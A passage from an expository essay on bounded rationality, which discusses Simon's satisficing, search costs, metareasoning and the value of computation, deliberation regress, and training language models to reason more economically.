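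Their own version corrects this. Each method searches for a probability distribution over states and actions that maximises a shared term plus an entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In planning, the entropy covers only uncertainty about the states, while in marginal inference it also includes uncertainty about which action the agent will take. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) applies the same correction to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy.

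Another common objective is the expected logarithm of the probability of success, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour assumed in the model beforehand. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) derives this objective by looking for the distribution closest to the one implied by success. If the logarithm of the probability of success equals the reward, the agent maximises expected reward minus the penalty. The penalty can lead the agent to choose a familiar action over a slightly better one.

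Recasting planning as inference lets planners use approximation methods from statistics, but hard problems remain hard. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' method gives the same answer as standard planning when the states are listed and visible, but they too have to approximate when many variables make up the state. Marginal MAP is NP-hard even for tree-shaped models.

### How much worst cases matter

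These hardness results all concern the worst case. They rule out, or make very unlikely, a fast method that gives the right answer to every problem in a class, but they do not imply that a typical problem is hard. For example, the tiger problem belongs to a PSPACE-complete class, yet a 1990s computer solved it. Someone could reasonably object that most real environments are manageable and that the hard ones are contrived.

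That objection works for a designer with a particular task in mind, but it is a weaker defence of a definition that covers all environments, including contrived ones. Legg and Hutter's set E, for example, contains environments that show the agent a logical puzzle and reward it only for a solution. The weight of these environments may not be negligible, since a short program can generate hard puzzles. However, an agent that fails at the puzzles loses only their share of the total, so it could still score well. The hardness results are a problem for the requirement to find the best action in every environment.

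A recent dispute concerns whether a worst-case proof can also settle a question about the particular case of human behaviour. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that building a system with human-like cognition by machine learning is intractable. In their argument, an engineer searches for a program before the program acts. They allow the finished program to run quickly, so any difficulty must come from finding it.

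They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free examples of situations and the ways people respond to them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance would. She may sometimes fail, as long as her probability of success is not negligible. Both this probability and the program's margin over chance may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than one over a polynomial.

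The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In this problem, a source produces pairs of inputs and outputs. Either some short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to determine which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it several times on examples from the source and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any program beat chance, she would know that a perfect predictor exists, and if none did, she could be almost certain that it does not. She would then have a fast solution to a supposedly intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for her task exists, and that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that departs from human behaviour in a vast number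 of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof replaces Dr. Ingenia's original task, learning from human behaviour, with a more general one. The step to Perfect-vs-Chance requires a method that can learn from any source whose examples a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is much more structured than an arbitrary source of this kind. A person's chess moves, for instance, mostly obey the rules of chess. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random.

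To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to learning tasks that don't involve human behaviour. The proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection that neural networks classify successfully, or even to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. He compares the mistake to calling one logical puzzle hard because it belongs to an NP-complete class, when that puzzle may be of a special kind that a computer solves quickly.

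Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and set a very low standard for success. Guerzhoy replies that they also possibly made her task much harder, by requiring her method to work on any source. He considers how the proof might be repaired. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps human behaviour includes examples that are as hard to learn as any. But people have limited working memory and often do long calculations on paper, and examples that included their written steps might be much easier to learn from. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to deal with learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit that behaviour, as those of convolutional neural networks suit images.

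Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no fast method can learn from every such source, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their abstract. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn, and nobody has proved that it is. Worst cases are a valid objection to a definition that refers to all environments, but a claim about human behaviour needs evidence about that behaviour.

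*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies a similar requirement to claims that a system has achieved artificial general intelligence. It treats such claims as undefined unless they specify a distribution of tasks and a budget of resources, among other things. Even then, according to its main theorem, no computable procedure can correctly decide whether any given system qualifies. Like Madani, Hanks and Condon's result, this rules out a single test that works for all programs, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program qualifies.

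## Herbert Simon's proposal to stop at a good enough option

People choose chess moves, jobs and houses without solving the planning problems that defeat exact methods. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon asked how an organism with limited knowledge and computing capacity could choose in this way and still count as rational. He answered that it searches until it finds a good enough option, then stops. He later called this satisficing. The broader idea, that a theory of rational choice should fit what the chooser can know and compute, became known as bounded rationality, a term he first used in 1957. Economists still treat the paper as a landmark, and *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) discusses it as part of a journal's series on milestones.

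### A simpler payoff

Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people do, or could, perform the computations needed to maximise expected utility in choices of any complexity. He admitted that his alternative rested on casual observation, and that people might make better decisions unconsciously than introspection suggests.

Simon first simplified the problem by giving outcomes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might accept any price of $15,000 or more. This minimum is the seller's aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once. If the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, the search ends with the first satisfactory offer.

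Chess players can save a great deal of work by stopping at a good enough move. A player who finds a forced checkmate can stop looking, because no other move gives a better result. Simon looked for a clearly good move, rather than the best one, in two middle-game positions. He needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations, out of about 10²⁴ legal ones over sixteen moves, eight by each side. Two positions are slight evidence, and the experiment does not show how good the chosen moves were.

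Thresholds also help when values have no common unit. A person comparing jobs can set separate minimums for salary, climate and pleasantness of work without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

A fixed threshold may be impossible to meet, or too easy. Simon suggested that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. The chooser can also look for more options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They tried to invent safer options that the problem did not allow. He called an organism more persistent if it responds to failure mainly by widening its search rather than by lowering its aspirations.

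### The best price to hold out for

In an appendix, Simon worked out how a well-informed seller would set the acceptance price for a house. Each day the seller chooses an acceptance price, takes the highest offer if it is above that price, and otherwise waits until the next day. The best acceptance price equals the average price the seller can expect from waiting and continuing to choose well. If the house must be sold by a certain day, the seller can calculate the acceptance prices by working backwards from that day.

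Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for four days, and each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 in some unit of money. On the last day the seller accepts any offer and gets an average of 0.5, so on the third day the seller should refuse offers below 0.5. The same reasoning gives thresholds of 0.625 on the second day and about 0.695 on the first, and an expected price of about 0.742.

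Using these thresholds takes almost no calculation, but Simon pointed out that finding them requires virtually complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without this information would start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust. Both sellers may lower their price over time, but the informed seller does so because fewer days remain, on a schedule fixed before the first offer, while the other does so because the offers have been disappointing.

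Mathematicians call the problem of selling something by a deadline the Cayley-Moser problem. In *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, Katriel (2025) assumes that offers arrive at random times, which reduces the problem to a simple differential equation with an explicit solution. The seller still knows the distribution of offers in advance.

### Optimising with search costs

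Economists could readily absorb Simon's idea by treating search as one more activity with costs and returns, as Stigler (1961) did in *The Economics of Information*. In his simplest example, half the sellers of a good ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking two lowers the expected minimum price to $2.25, and asking three lowers it to $2.125. Each further quotation saves less than the one before, and the buyer should stop when the saving no longer covers the cost of asking. In a 1967 article quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2014), Stigler wrote that information costs are "the costs of transportation from ignorance to omniscience," and that traders can seldom afford complete information.

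If Stigler is right, a satisficer may simply be a maximiser who has counted the cost of searching. To test this, suppose again that offers for a house fall evenly between 0 and 1, but now there is no deadline and each offer costs 0.02 to obtain. With an offer of x in hand, another offer is an improvement only if it exceeds x. This happens with probability 1 − x, and the average improvement is then (1 − x)/2. The seller should accept x when the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost:

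0.02 = (1 − x)² / 2, which gives x = 0.8

| Lowest offer accepted | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average search cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

At the best threshold, the net result equals the threshold, because the seller does equally well by taking 0.8 now or continuing. *13.5 Search*, part of an economics textbook, derives the equivalent rule for buyers, who should accept any price below the total they expect to spend on the purchase, including search costs.

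A seller with an aspiration level of 0.8 behaves exactly like a maximiser in this example. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) accepted the formal equivalence and noted that he had demonstrated it himself with the sale of a house. He also allowed that aspiration levels might, in the long run, settle where an optimiser would put them. But he denied that people generally could find the threshold by this calculation, because they would have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation already too complex for them.

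The calculation can give the wrong threshold if its assumptions about the offers are wrong. If offers actually range from 0 to 0.8, the correct threshold is about 0.62, and a seller who holds out for 0.8 keeps paying for offers and never sells. Stigler conceded that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much search is rational, and he left that case to others. He thought buyers usually have some general knowledge of how much prices vary.

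A seller might use a cruder rule that needs no probabilities, starting with a threshold of 0.9 and lowering it by 0.05 after each refusal. With offers between 0 and 1, this seller nets about 0.77 on average, close to the best possible 0.80. With offers between 0 and 0.8, the seller nets about 0.53, well short of the best possible 0.62, but does sell the house.

A defender of Stigler could reply that a rational seller would learn the distribution from the offers, but this makes the calculation larger. The seller then needs a threshold for every possible run of offers, much as a plan for the tiger problem needs an action for every sequence of sounds. Simon complained that theories of this kind multiply the computation facing the decision-maker, who must also work out whether better estimates are worth the effort of getting them. If the theory also counts the effort of working that out, the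 decision-maker has to decide how long to spend on it.

The search-cost theory can therefore describe the threshold an experienced seller ends up with, but it does not explain how a seller with little information finds one. *Simplifying Herbert Simon* (Sent, 2005) argues that economists misrepresent Simon when they use bounded rationality to strengthen mainstream theory.

Simon also cited evidence that people often don't even behave as if they had maximised. In one kind of experiment, subjects predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% Xs and 30% Os. A subject who always guessed X would be right 70% of the time. Most subjects instead guess X about 70% of the time, and are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). This is evidence against maximising as a description of behaviour, but it isn't direct evidence for satisficing. It also doesn't show that the best answer was too hard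 to compute, because the subjects seem to have been looking for a pattern that wasn't there.

### Judging the procedure

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon named the two standards in this dispute. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals under the conditions it faces. It is procedurally rational if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation." Suppose the goal is to find the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. The prices and contents of the foods then determine the substantively rational diet, regardless of who has to find it. Procedural rationality concerns how to find that diet, which depends on the abilities of the person or machine doing the work.

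Simon argued that prescribing the best solution is pointless if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. His example was the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 25 cities there are about 3 × 10²³ routes, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about ten million years. Simon concluded that finding the optimum was infeasible for problems of any substantial size. This was too pessimistic, because researchers have since found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities using methods that rule out most routes without checking each one. But no known method is fast for every list of cities, and a good route is often enough.

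Procedural rationality can include optimising. Simon and three colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's production level. They assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula, which made the best level easy to compute and dependent only on average expected sales. They did not believe that real costs were quadratic, and hoped only that the best decision in the model would be a good one in the factory. Simon counted this as satisficing, as he did finding a satisfactory solution to a more realistic model. He agreed that one could describe both as optimisation that takes the computation required into account, but thought this missed the change of task, from describing the best solution to designing a procedure that people could use.

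### Search as part of intelligence

Allen Newell and Simon applied these ideas to artificial intelligence in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They described a problem as a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. A system with unlimited resources could generate candidates until one passed the test. Real systems can take only a limited number of steps, so Newell and Simon held that intelligence in such systems consists of "making wise choices of what to do next."

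Newell and Simon used the equation AX + B = CX + D as an example. One program could try numbers for X until both sides matched. Another could subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C, reaching the answer without a wrong step. The second program searches less because it uses more knowledge about equations. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. A problem is hard because solving it without the relevant knowledge would take a lot of search, and an intelligent system avoids most of that search.

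A better description of a problem can remove the need to search. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles that each cover two neighbouring squares will fill it. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, a program could try every arrangement to find out whether 31 tiles can cover the remaining 62 squares. A second program could notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. Legg and Hutter's measure would not distinguish between the two programs if they gave the same answers, but for Newell and Simon the second is clearly more intelligent.

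Their account also requires the environment to have some pattern. If solutions are distributed randomly among the candidates, no system can search for them more intelligently than another, although one may find them sooner by luck.

Newell and Simon presented all this as a generalisation from experience with people and programs. They reported that grandmasters seldom examine more than 100 branches before a move, while some chess programs examined a million, and they doubted that brute-force search would produce good chess. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue showed superior chess intelligence if intelligence is defined by success, but on Newell and Simon's account much of that success was due to the speed of its hardware.

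Their comparison leaves out the work of acquiring knowledge. They estimated that a master relies on something like 50,000 stored patterns, which take years of study and play to learn. Counting only the branches examined during a game makes the master look very efficient, for the same reason that a program with a stored table of chess endings looks efficient.

### Choosing the threshold and the method

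Newell and Simon remarked that one can guarantee success by setting aspiration levels low, or failure by setting them high. This is a serious problem for a definition of intelligence based on satisficing. An agent that is satisfied with anything always succeeds after one step, so the definition needs an outside standard for the threshold or for how the agent adjusts it.

Simon called his rule for adjusting aspirations a "vague principle." The rule does not specify where to start or how far to move after each success or failure. The seller who started at 0.9 and moved down in steps of 0.05 did fairly well, but those numbers were arbitrary, and someone who sells one house in a lifetime has little chance to improve them. Simon acknowledged that a rational process might also govern the aspiration level, and that judging whether one procedure is more rational than another usually requires a broader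 standard that covers both.

The method of searching may matter as much as the threshold. In Stigler's example, suppose each quotation costs 10 cents. If the buyer has to decide in advance how many sellers to ask, three is best, with an expected total of $2.425 including the search. A buyer who asks one seller at a time and stops at the first $2 quotation expects to spend only $2.20. Asking three sellers is therefore best only among plans that fix the number in advance. One could also extend the comparison to every program the buyer could run.

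Simon noted that any model of rational choice has to treat some things as fixed, and that some of these may lie "within the skin" of the organism. Limited computing capacity can constrain its choices just as its top running speed does. A habit of asking exactly three sellers might be another such limit, and then the buyer cannot do better than $2.425. But if the buyer can learn to ask one seller at a time, the habit wastes more than 20 cents on every purchase.

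## Deciding how long to deliberate

An agent can stop deliberating and act once the likely benefit of further thought no longer justifies the time and computation it would take. In 1971, I. J. Good proposed including deliberation costs in expected utility, an approach known as Type II rationality, as distinct from perfect rationality, or Type I. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), Good had suggested in 1968 that a chess program could choose which lines of play to search by estimating how much each search would improve its move.

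If deliberation were free, an agent would have no reason to stop. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a piece of lore in Bayesian decision theory that free information can only help, because at worst it leaves people where they started. On this view, in any apparent exception the information was not really free. The same argument covers free computation, since an agent loses nothing by finishing a calculation that does not change its choice.

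Type II rationality still seems unrealistic because it requires perfect management of deliberation, as Furcy (1999) notes in a summary of the first chapter of Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*. A Type II agent accounts for the computation it uses to think about its moves, but Good's definition doesn't specify how the agent finds the right amount of thinking, or whether it must also account for the computation used to find that amount.

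### Answers that improve with time

Many algorithms produce nothing useful until they finish, which makes it hard to trade time for quality. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper he first presented in 1987, listed three properties that reasoning should have when time may run short:

- over some range of available time, more computation should increase the net value of the result;
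- a small cut in the available time should cause only a small loss of value;
- the system should use whichever of its strategies has the highest net value for the problem and the time available.

Net value here is the value of a better answer after allowing for the delay. Horvitz called the third property "bounded optimality", and his version compares only the strategies a system already has. Russell and Subramanian later used the name for the best of all the programs a machine can run.

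Horvitz's main example is a program that monitors a patient in intensive care and has to estimate the probability of a condition before recommending a costly treatment. One strategy runs many random simulations, and its estimate improves slowly at first but eventually becomes precise. Another leaves out the less important parts of the medical model, and gives a rough estimate quickly but improves little after that. Horvitz drew the curves without numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the simulations give an answer worth 0.2 after 1 minute, 0.6 after 4 and 0.9 after 10, and the simplified model gives answers worth 0.5, 0.62 and 0.65 at the same times. Suppose also that an answer loses 2% of its value per minute if the patient is stable, and 20% if the patient is getting worse.

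| Minutes of computation | Simulations, stable patient | Simplified model, stable patient | Simulations, worsening patient | Simplified model, worsening patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The program should run the simulations for 10 minutes for the stable patient, but use the simplified model and answer after 1 minute for the worsening one. The medical question is the same in both cases, and only the harm from delay differs. In Horvitz's example, a physician estimates this harm for the program in advance, including how quickly it rises in each kind of emergency.

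Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. Such algorithms always have an answer ready, and Dean and Boddy also wanted a scheduler to be able to suspend and resume them with little overhead. Their example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt. Each object appears from behind a partition and must be classified before it reaches the end of the belt. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time for one and sometimes very little. A method that gives no answer until a fixed time has passed will fail when the belt is busy and leave spare time unused when it is quiet.

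Dean and Boddy describe each decision procedure by a performance profile, which gives the expected value of its answer after any amount of time. Suppose a robot has to classify several objects by the same deadline, and each extra second on an object improves its classification less than the one before. The robot should then give each second to the object whose classification will improve most. For example, if successive seconds add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06 to the expected value for one object, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for another, a robot with four seconds should spend two on each, for a total of 1.25. Spending all four on the first object would add only about 0.94. If the deadlines differ, Dean and Boddy's scheduler works backwards from the last one, and its schedule can be made as close to the best as one likes by using short enough slices of time.

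The method assumes that the robot's reactions to different objects do not affect one another and that the performance profiles are known. Dean and Boddy also leave out the time needed for scheduling, on the grounds that their scheduling method is simple and the robot has only a few objects to think about at once. This is reasonable for a conveyor belt, but it means that the calculation accounts for only some of the robot's computation.

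### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform before acting. Russell and Wefald, who developed a theory of it from the late 1980s, treated computations as actions with expected values. A computation takes time and may change which action the agent chooses, but it has no direct effect on the outside world.

Suppose a game-playing program knows that move A is worth 0.6, while move B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Without further thought it should choose A, because B is worth only 0.5 on average. A computation that costs 0.05 would reveal B's exact value. Half the time the program would then switch to B and get 1, and half the time it would keep A and get 0.6, for an average of 0.8. The value of the computation is the improvement minus the cost:

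0.8 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.15

The same computation is worth more or less depending on the alternative.

| Value of A | Choice without computing | Expected gain from knowing B | Value of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | either | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | A | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1.0 | A | 0 | −0.05 |

Computing is most useful when the two moves look equally good, and useless when A is worth 1, because then no result about B would change the program's choice.

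Now suppose the program has to establish two yes-or-no facts, with 0.05 deducted for each computation, and that B is worth 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. After the first answer, B is still equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, so the program would still choose A. If the program looks only one step ahead, it will give the first computation a value of −0.05 and stop. But the two computations together raise the expected result from 0.6 to 0.8, which is a net gain of 0.10 after the 0.10 deduction.

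Russell and Wefald's full definition avoids this mistake. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that it defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. On this definition, the first step is worth 0.10, and the agent should stop only when no computation has a positive value. But the program now has to consider whole sequences of computations to evaluate one.

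### Choosing computations in sequence

Hay and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2012, treat the choice of computations as a sequential decision problem. At each step, the agent either performs another computation, which reduces its reward by c, or stops and takes the action that looks best. What it should do next depends on the results so far. Listening in the tiger problem has the same structure, because each listen takes a point off the agent's score and changes its belief without moving the tiger. Unlike a sound, though, the result of a computation is something the agent could in principle deduce from what it already knows.

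They prove that if one more computation would be worthwhile by itself, the best policy is to continue. But a rule that looks only one step ahead can stop when the best policy would continue, often because it takes more than one result to change the agent's choice. A better approximation, which Hay and colleagues call the blinkered policy, looks many steps ahead but considers computations about only one action at a time. In the example with two yes-or-no facts, both facts concern move B, so the blinkered policy continues and gains 0.10.

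In a test with 25 possible actions, the computations were simulations that each ended in success or failure. Over 1,000 trials and a wide range of penalties per simulation, the blinkered policy had a lower total loss than the other policies, counting both poor choices and the penalties for simulating. Lowering the penalty soon stopped helping the one-step rule, because the rule quickly reached positions in which no single simulation could change its choice.

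On average, the best policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the first example, knowing B is worth 0.2 and each computation lowers utility by 0.05, so the limit is four. A single run can exceed the limit, even when the agent follows the best policy. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of the second action lowers utility by 0.005. The best rule is to stop as soon as successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. However, any two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9, which leaves the agent as uncertain as it was before them. About one run in 650 is still undecided after 16 simulations. The agent should then continue, because the utility it has already lost doesn't depend on what it does next,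 even though its total loss will pass 0.083, the value at the beginning of knowing the true success rate.

The best computation to do next can also depend on moves that it does not examine. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one move is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and a second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Examining either move reveals its exact value but subtracts 0.2 from the final result. If these are the only moves, the agent should examine the first move first, which gives an expected net result of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If there is also a third move known to be worth exactly 1, the agent should start with the second move, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first. No method that gives each computation a fixed score, regardless of the other moves available, can get both cases right.

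Russell and Wefald applied the one-step rule to the board game Othello, with results that Hay and colleagues call encouraging. Hay and colleagues ran their own experiments on Go, using a small 9-by-9 board. Many Go programs evaluate moves by simulating the rest of the game thousands of times. UCT, a common method for choosing what to simulate, comes from the theory of slot machines, where a gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, so it avoids moves that look bad. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and may be worthwhile if the result could change the choice. UCT also has no built-in rule for when to stop simulating.

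The researchers modified Pachi, a strong Go program, so that it chose the first move of each simulated game by estimating the value of further simulations. It stopped simulating when that estimate fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. The modified program played against a version that used UCT throughout, and won 64% of 1,000 games when allowed 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves, and with more, because saved simulations were worth little. The researchers picked the threshold by trying several values against the same opponent, so the 64% may slightly overstate the advantage. The modified program still used UCT for the later moves of each simulated game, for which they had no better method.

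### Who decides how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Suppose the program choosing between A and B doesn't know whether revealing B will lower its utility by 0.05 or 0.45, and thinks the two equally likely. The average loss is 0.25, which is more than the gain of 0.2, so it should choose A at once. If it first estimated the loss, it could reveal B only when the loss was 0.05, for an average net gain of 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.075. The estimate is therefore worthwhile if making it lowers utility by less than 0.075. But the program may not know whether it does, and finding out would take another computation whose value is also uncertain, which leads to an infinite regress.

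The statistician Leonard Savage noticed the problem while laying the foundations of expected utility theory in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He imagined a person who can win a prize by guessing which of two eggs is good. The person might guess differently for a dollar than for a penny, because a penny is not worth careful thought, but Savage's theory requires the same guess in both cases. He proposed to handle this by "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", which he admitted was far from true of complicated decisions. Treating calculation as an act that the person chooses would be more realistic, but he suspected that any formal attempt to do so would lead to "fruitless and endless regression."

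Savage also recognised that, even if calculation took no time or effort, following his theory fully would require people to choose one policy for the rest of their lives, covering every detail and every possible state of the world. He wrote that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. He proposed applying the theory to small, artificially simplified problems instead. He could not state rules for choosing those problems and thought that the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience, so the theory did not cover the initial decision about what to think about.

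In 1967 Savage returned to the question with the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so expected utility theory requires them to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox".

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with Savage's question. Economists had begun to explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, taking into account the effort it takes. This seemed inconsistent to Lipman, because if finding the best action is too hard, there is no obvious reason why finding the best procedure should be easy. Using another procedure to choose the procedure raises the same difficulty again.

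In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a second payment of $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The number is written down in front of the agent, so in one sense the agent knows what the second payment is. If the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, both options have an expected value of $100. Testing the number would raise the expected payment to $150, so the test is worth up to $50. Lipman's model has to include the test as an option. But the agent may not know how hard the test is, so the model also needs options such as buying a book of algorithms, and the agent may be unsure about those too.

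Lipman builds the model in stages. He starts with the available actions, then adds every procedure the agent could use to reduce its uncertainty about them, then every procedure for reducing its uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. The process reaches a fixed point when another stage would add no new options. Lipman shows that the finite stages may never reach one, but that the process always does if one combines all the finite stages and continues from there, repeating this as often as necessary. At the fixed point, the model contains everything the agent could do to improve its choice, including every way of thinking about how to think. Lipman argues that the agent must then choose whatever it perceives to be best, because it has no further option for reconsidering.

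This answers the charge of inconsistency. An economist can assume that a person with limited reasoning uses the "optimal" procedure if "optimal" means best as the person perceives it. The economist constructs the infinite sequence, and Lipman says explicitly that the agent does not think through all of it. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser had analysed the regress in 1988. Lipman discovered their work after finishing his own, and notes that both their approach and their conclusions differ from his.

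However, the fixed point does not determine how long an agent should think. Lipman's proof shows that a suitable set of options exists, but not that a machine could search or even list it. He also allows the agent's perceptions to be completely wrong. An agent that always takes the first option because it believes thinking is useless satisfies his condition, as does one that judges well when to stop. A definition of intelligence has to distinguish these agents, so it needs an outside standard for judging perceptions, much as satisficing needs one for aspiration levels.

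Philosophers have also questioned whether the regress has to start. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, discusses a person out for a walk who could at any moment turn round, start running or do mental arithmetic, but could not evaluate all these options. The textbook argues that the principle of maximising expected utility does not require any calculation, so a walker who keeps going out of habit satisfies it if keeping going is best. On this view the principle does not create a regress, but a designer who has to build the walker still needs some way to find good habits. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) offers a solution meant to cover both the regress and other puzzles about limited reasoners.

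In practice, designers stop the regress themselves. Horvitz wrote that they would have to limit the effort spent on metareasoning by experiment or rule of thumb. Sometimes they can calculate how much metareasoning is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an action of known value and one that a program can evaluate only by simulation, where each simulation reduces the program's utility by c. They prove that the best policy never runs more than about 1/(4c) simulations, and that a computer can find this policy in time proportional to 1/c². If c is 0.001, the program runs fewer than 250 simulations, but working out when to stop takes on the order of a million steps. That calculation is worthwhile if each simulation takes an hour, but not if it takes a microsecond. A designer who faces the same kind of choice many times can calculate the policy once and store it.

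### People and language models

If people manage their thinking well, they presumably rely on habits of this kind. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats a policy for choosing computations as a mathematical description of a strategy that a person could use. Researchers can therefore calculate the best policy for a task and compare it with what people do.

Frederick Callaway and colleagues made this comparison in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022). Participants planned routes through a network of locations. The reward at each location stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the clicks recorded which steps each person considered, in what order, and when they stopped. The researchers compared these records with the best policy and with several simple rules, including best-first search, which always extends the route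 that looks most promising so far. Best-first search was nearly optimal in some versions of the task but not in others. People changed their strategies to suit the task, and the best policy described their behavior better overall than any single simple rule, although they also departed from it in systematic ways.

This is good evidence that people adjust their planning to its costs and benefits. It is less direct evidence about computation, because a click reveals a fact that the participant could not have worked out by thinking. Clicking is also slower and more deliberate than imagining the next step. The researchers used computers to find the optimal policy, so the match does not show how people find a good strategy, which they may learn by practice.

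A similar choice arises for language models, many of which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Every additional word takes computing time. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths applied the value of computation directly, training models with a reward that penalised unnecessary reasoning. Three models trained this way produced 20 to 37% less text than the same models with standard methods for eliciting reasoning, and performed about as well.

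*AdaptThink* (2025), by Jiajie Zhang and colleagues, gives a model a simpler choice between reasoning first and answering at once. The researchers had found that skipping the reasoning worked at least as well on relatively easy problems, so they used reinforcement learning to encourage a model to answer at once whenever this did not lower its overall performance. On three sets of mathematics problems, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters gave answers 53% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.4%. The original model had clearly been writing more than it needed to. It is less clear why accuracy rose. Extra reasoning may have led the model into mistakes, but further training on mathematics could also have helped.

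This kind of training suits problems with a single correct answer, because a program can check whether shorter reasoning made the answers worse. For open-ended work, someone first has to decide how much a better answer is worth, as Horvitz's physician did for the patient. It is also hard to predict from average reasoning length how two models would compare if users allowed much more or much less reasoning.

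Neither group's model calculates the value of each further sentence while it answers. Training samples many responses beforehand, rewards the better ones, and stores the result in the model's parameters. This ends the regress as a stored policy does, but the count of words saved leaves out the computation used in training. Training also rewards the model for its results rather than evaluating each computation separately, so it is closer to searching for the best whole program than to Russell and Wefald's original method.

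## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian proposed defining intelligence by the best program, rather than the best action or the best series of computations. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better on average over the environments the agent may face.

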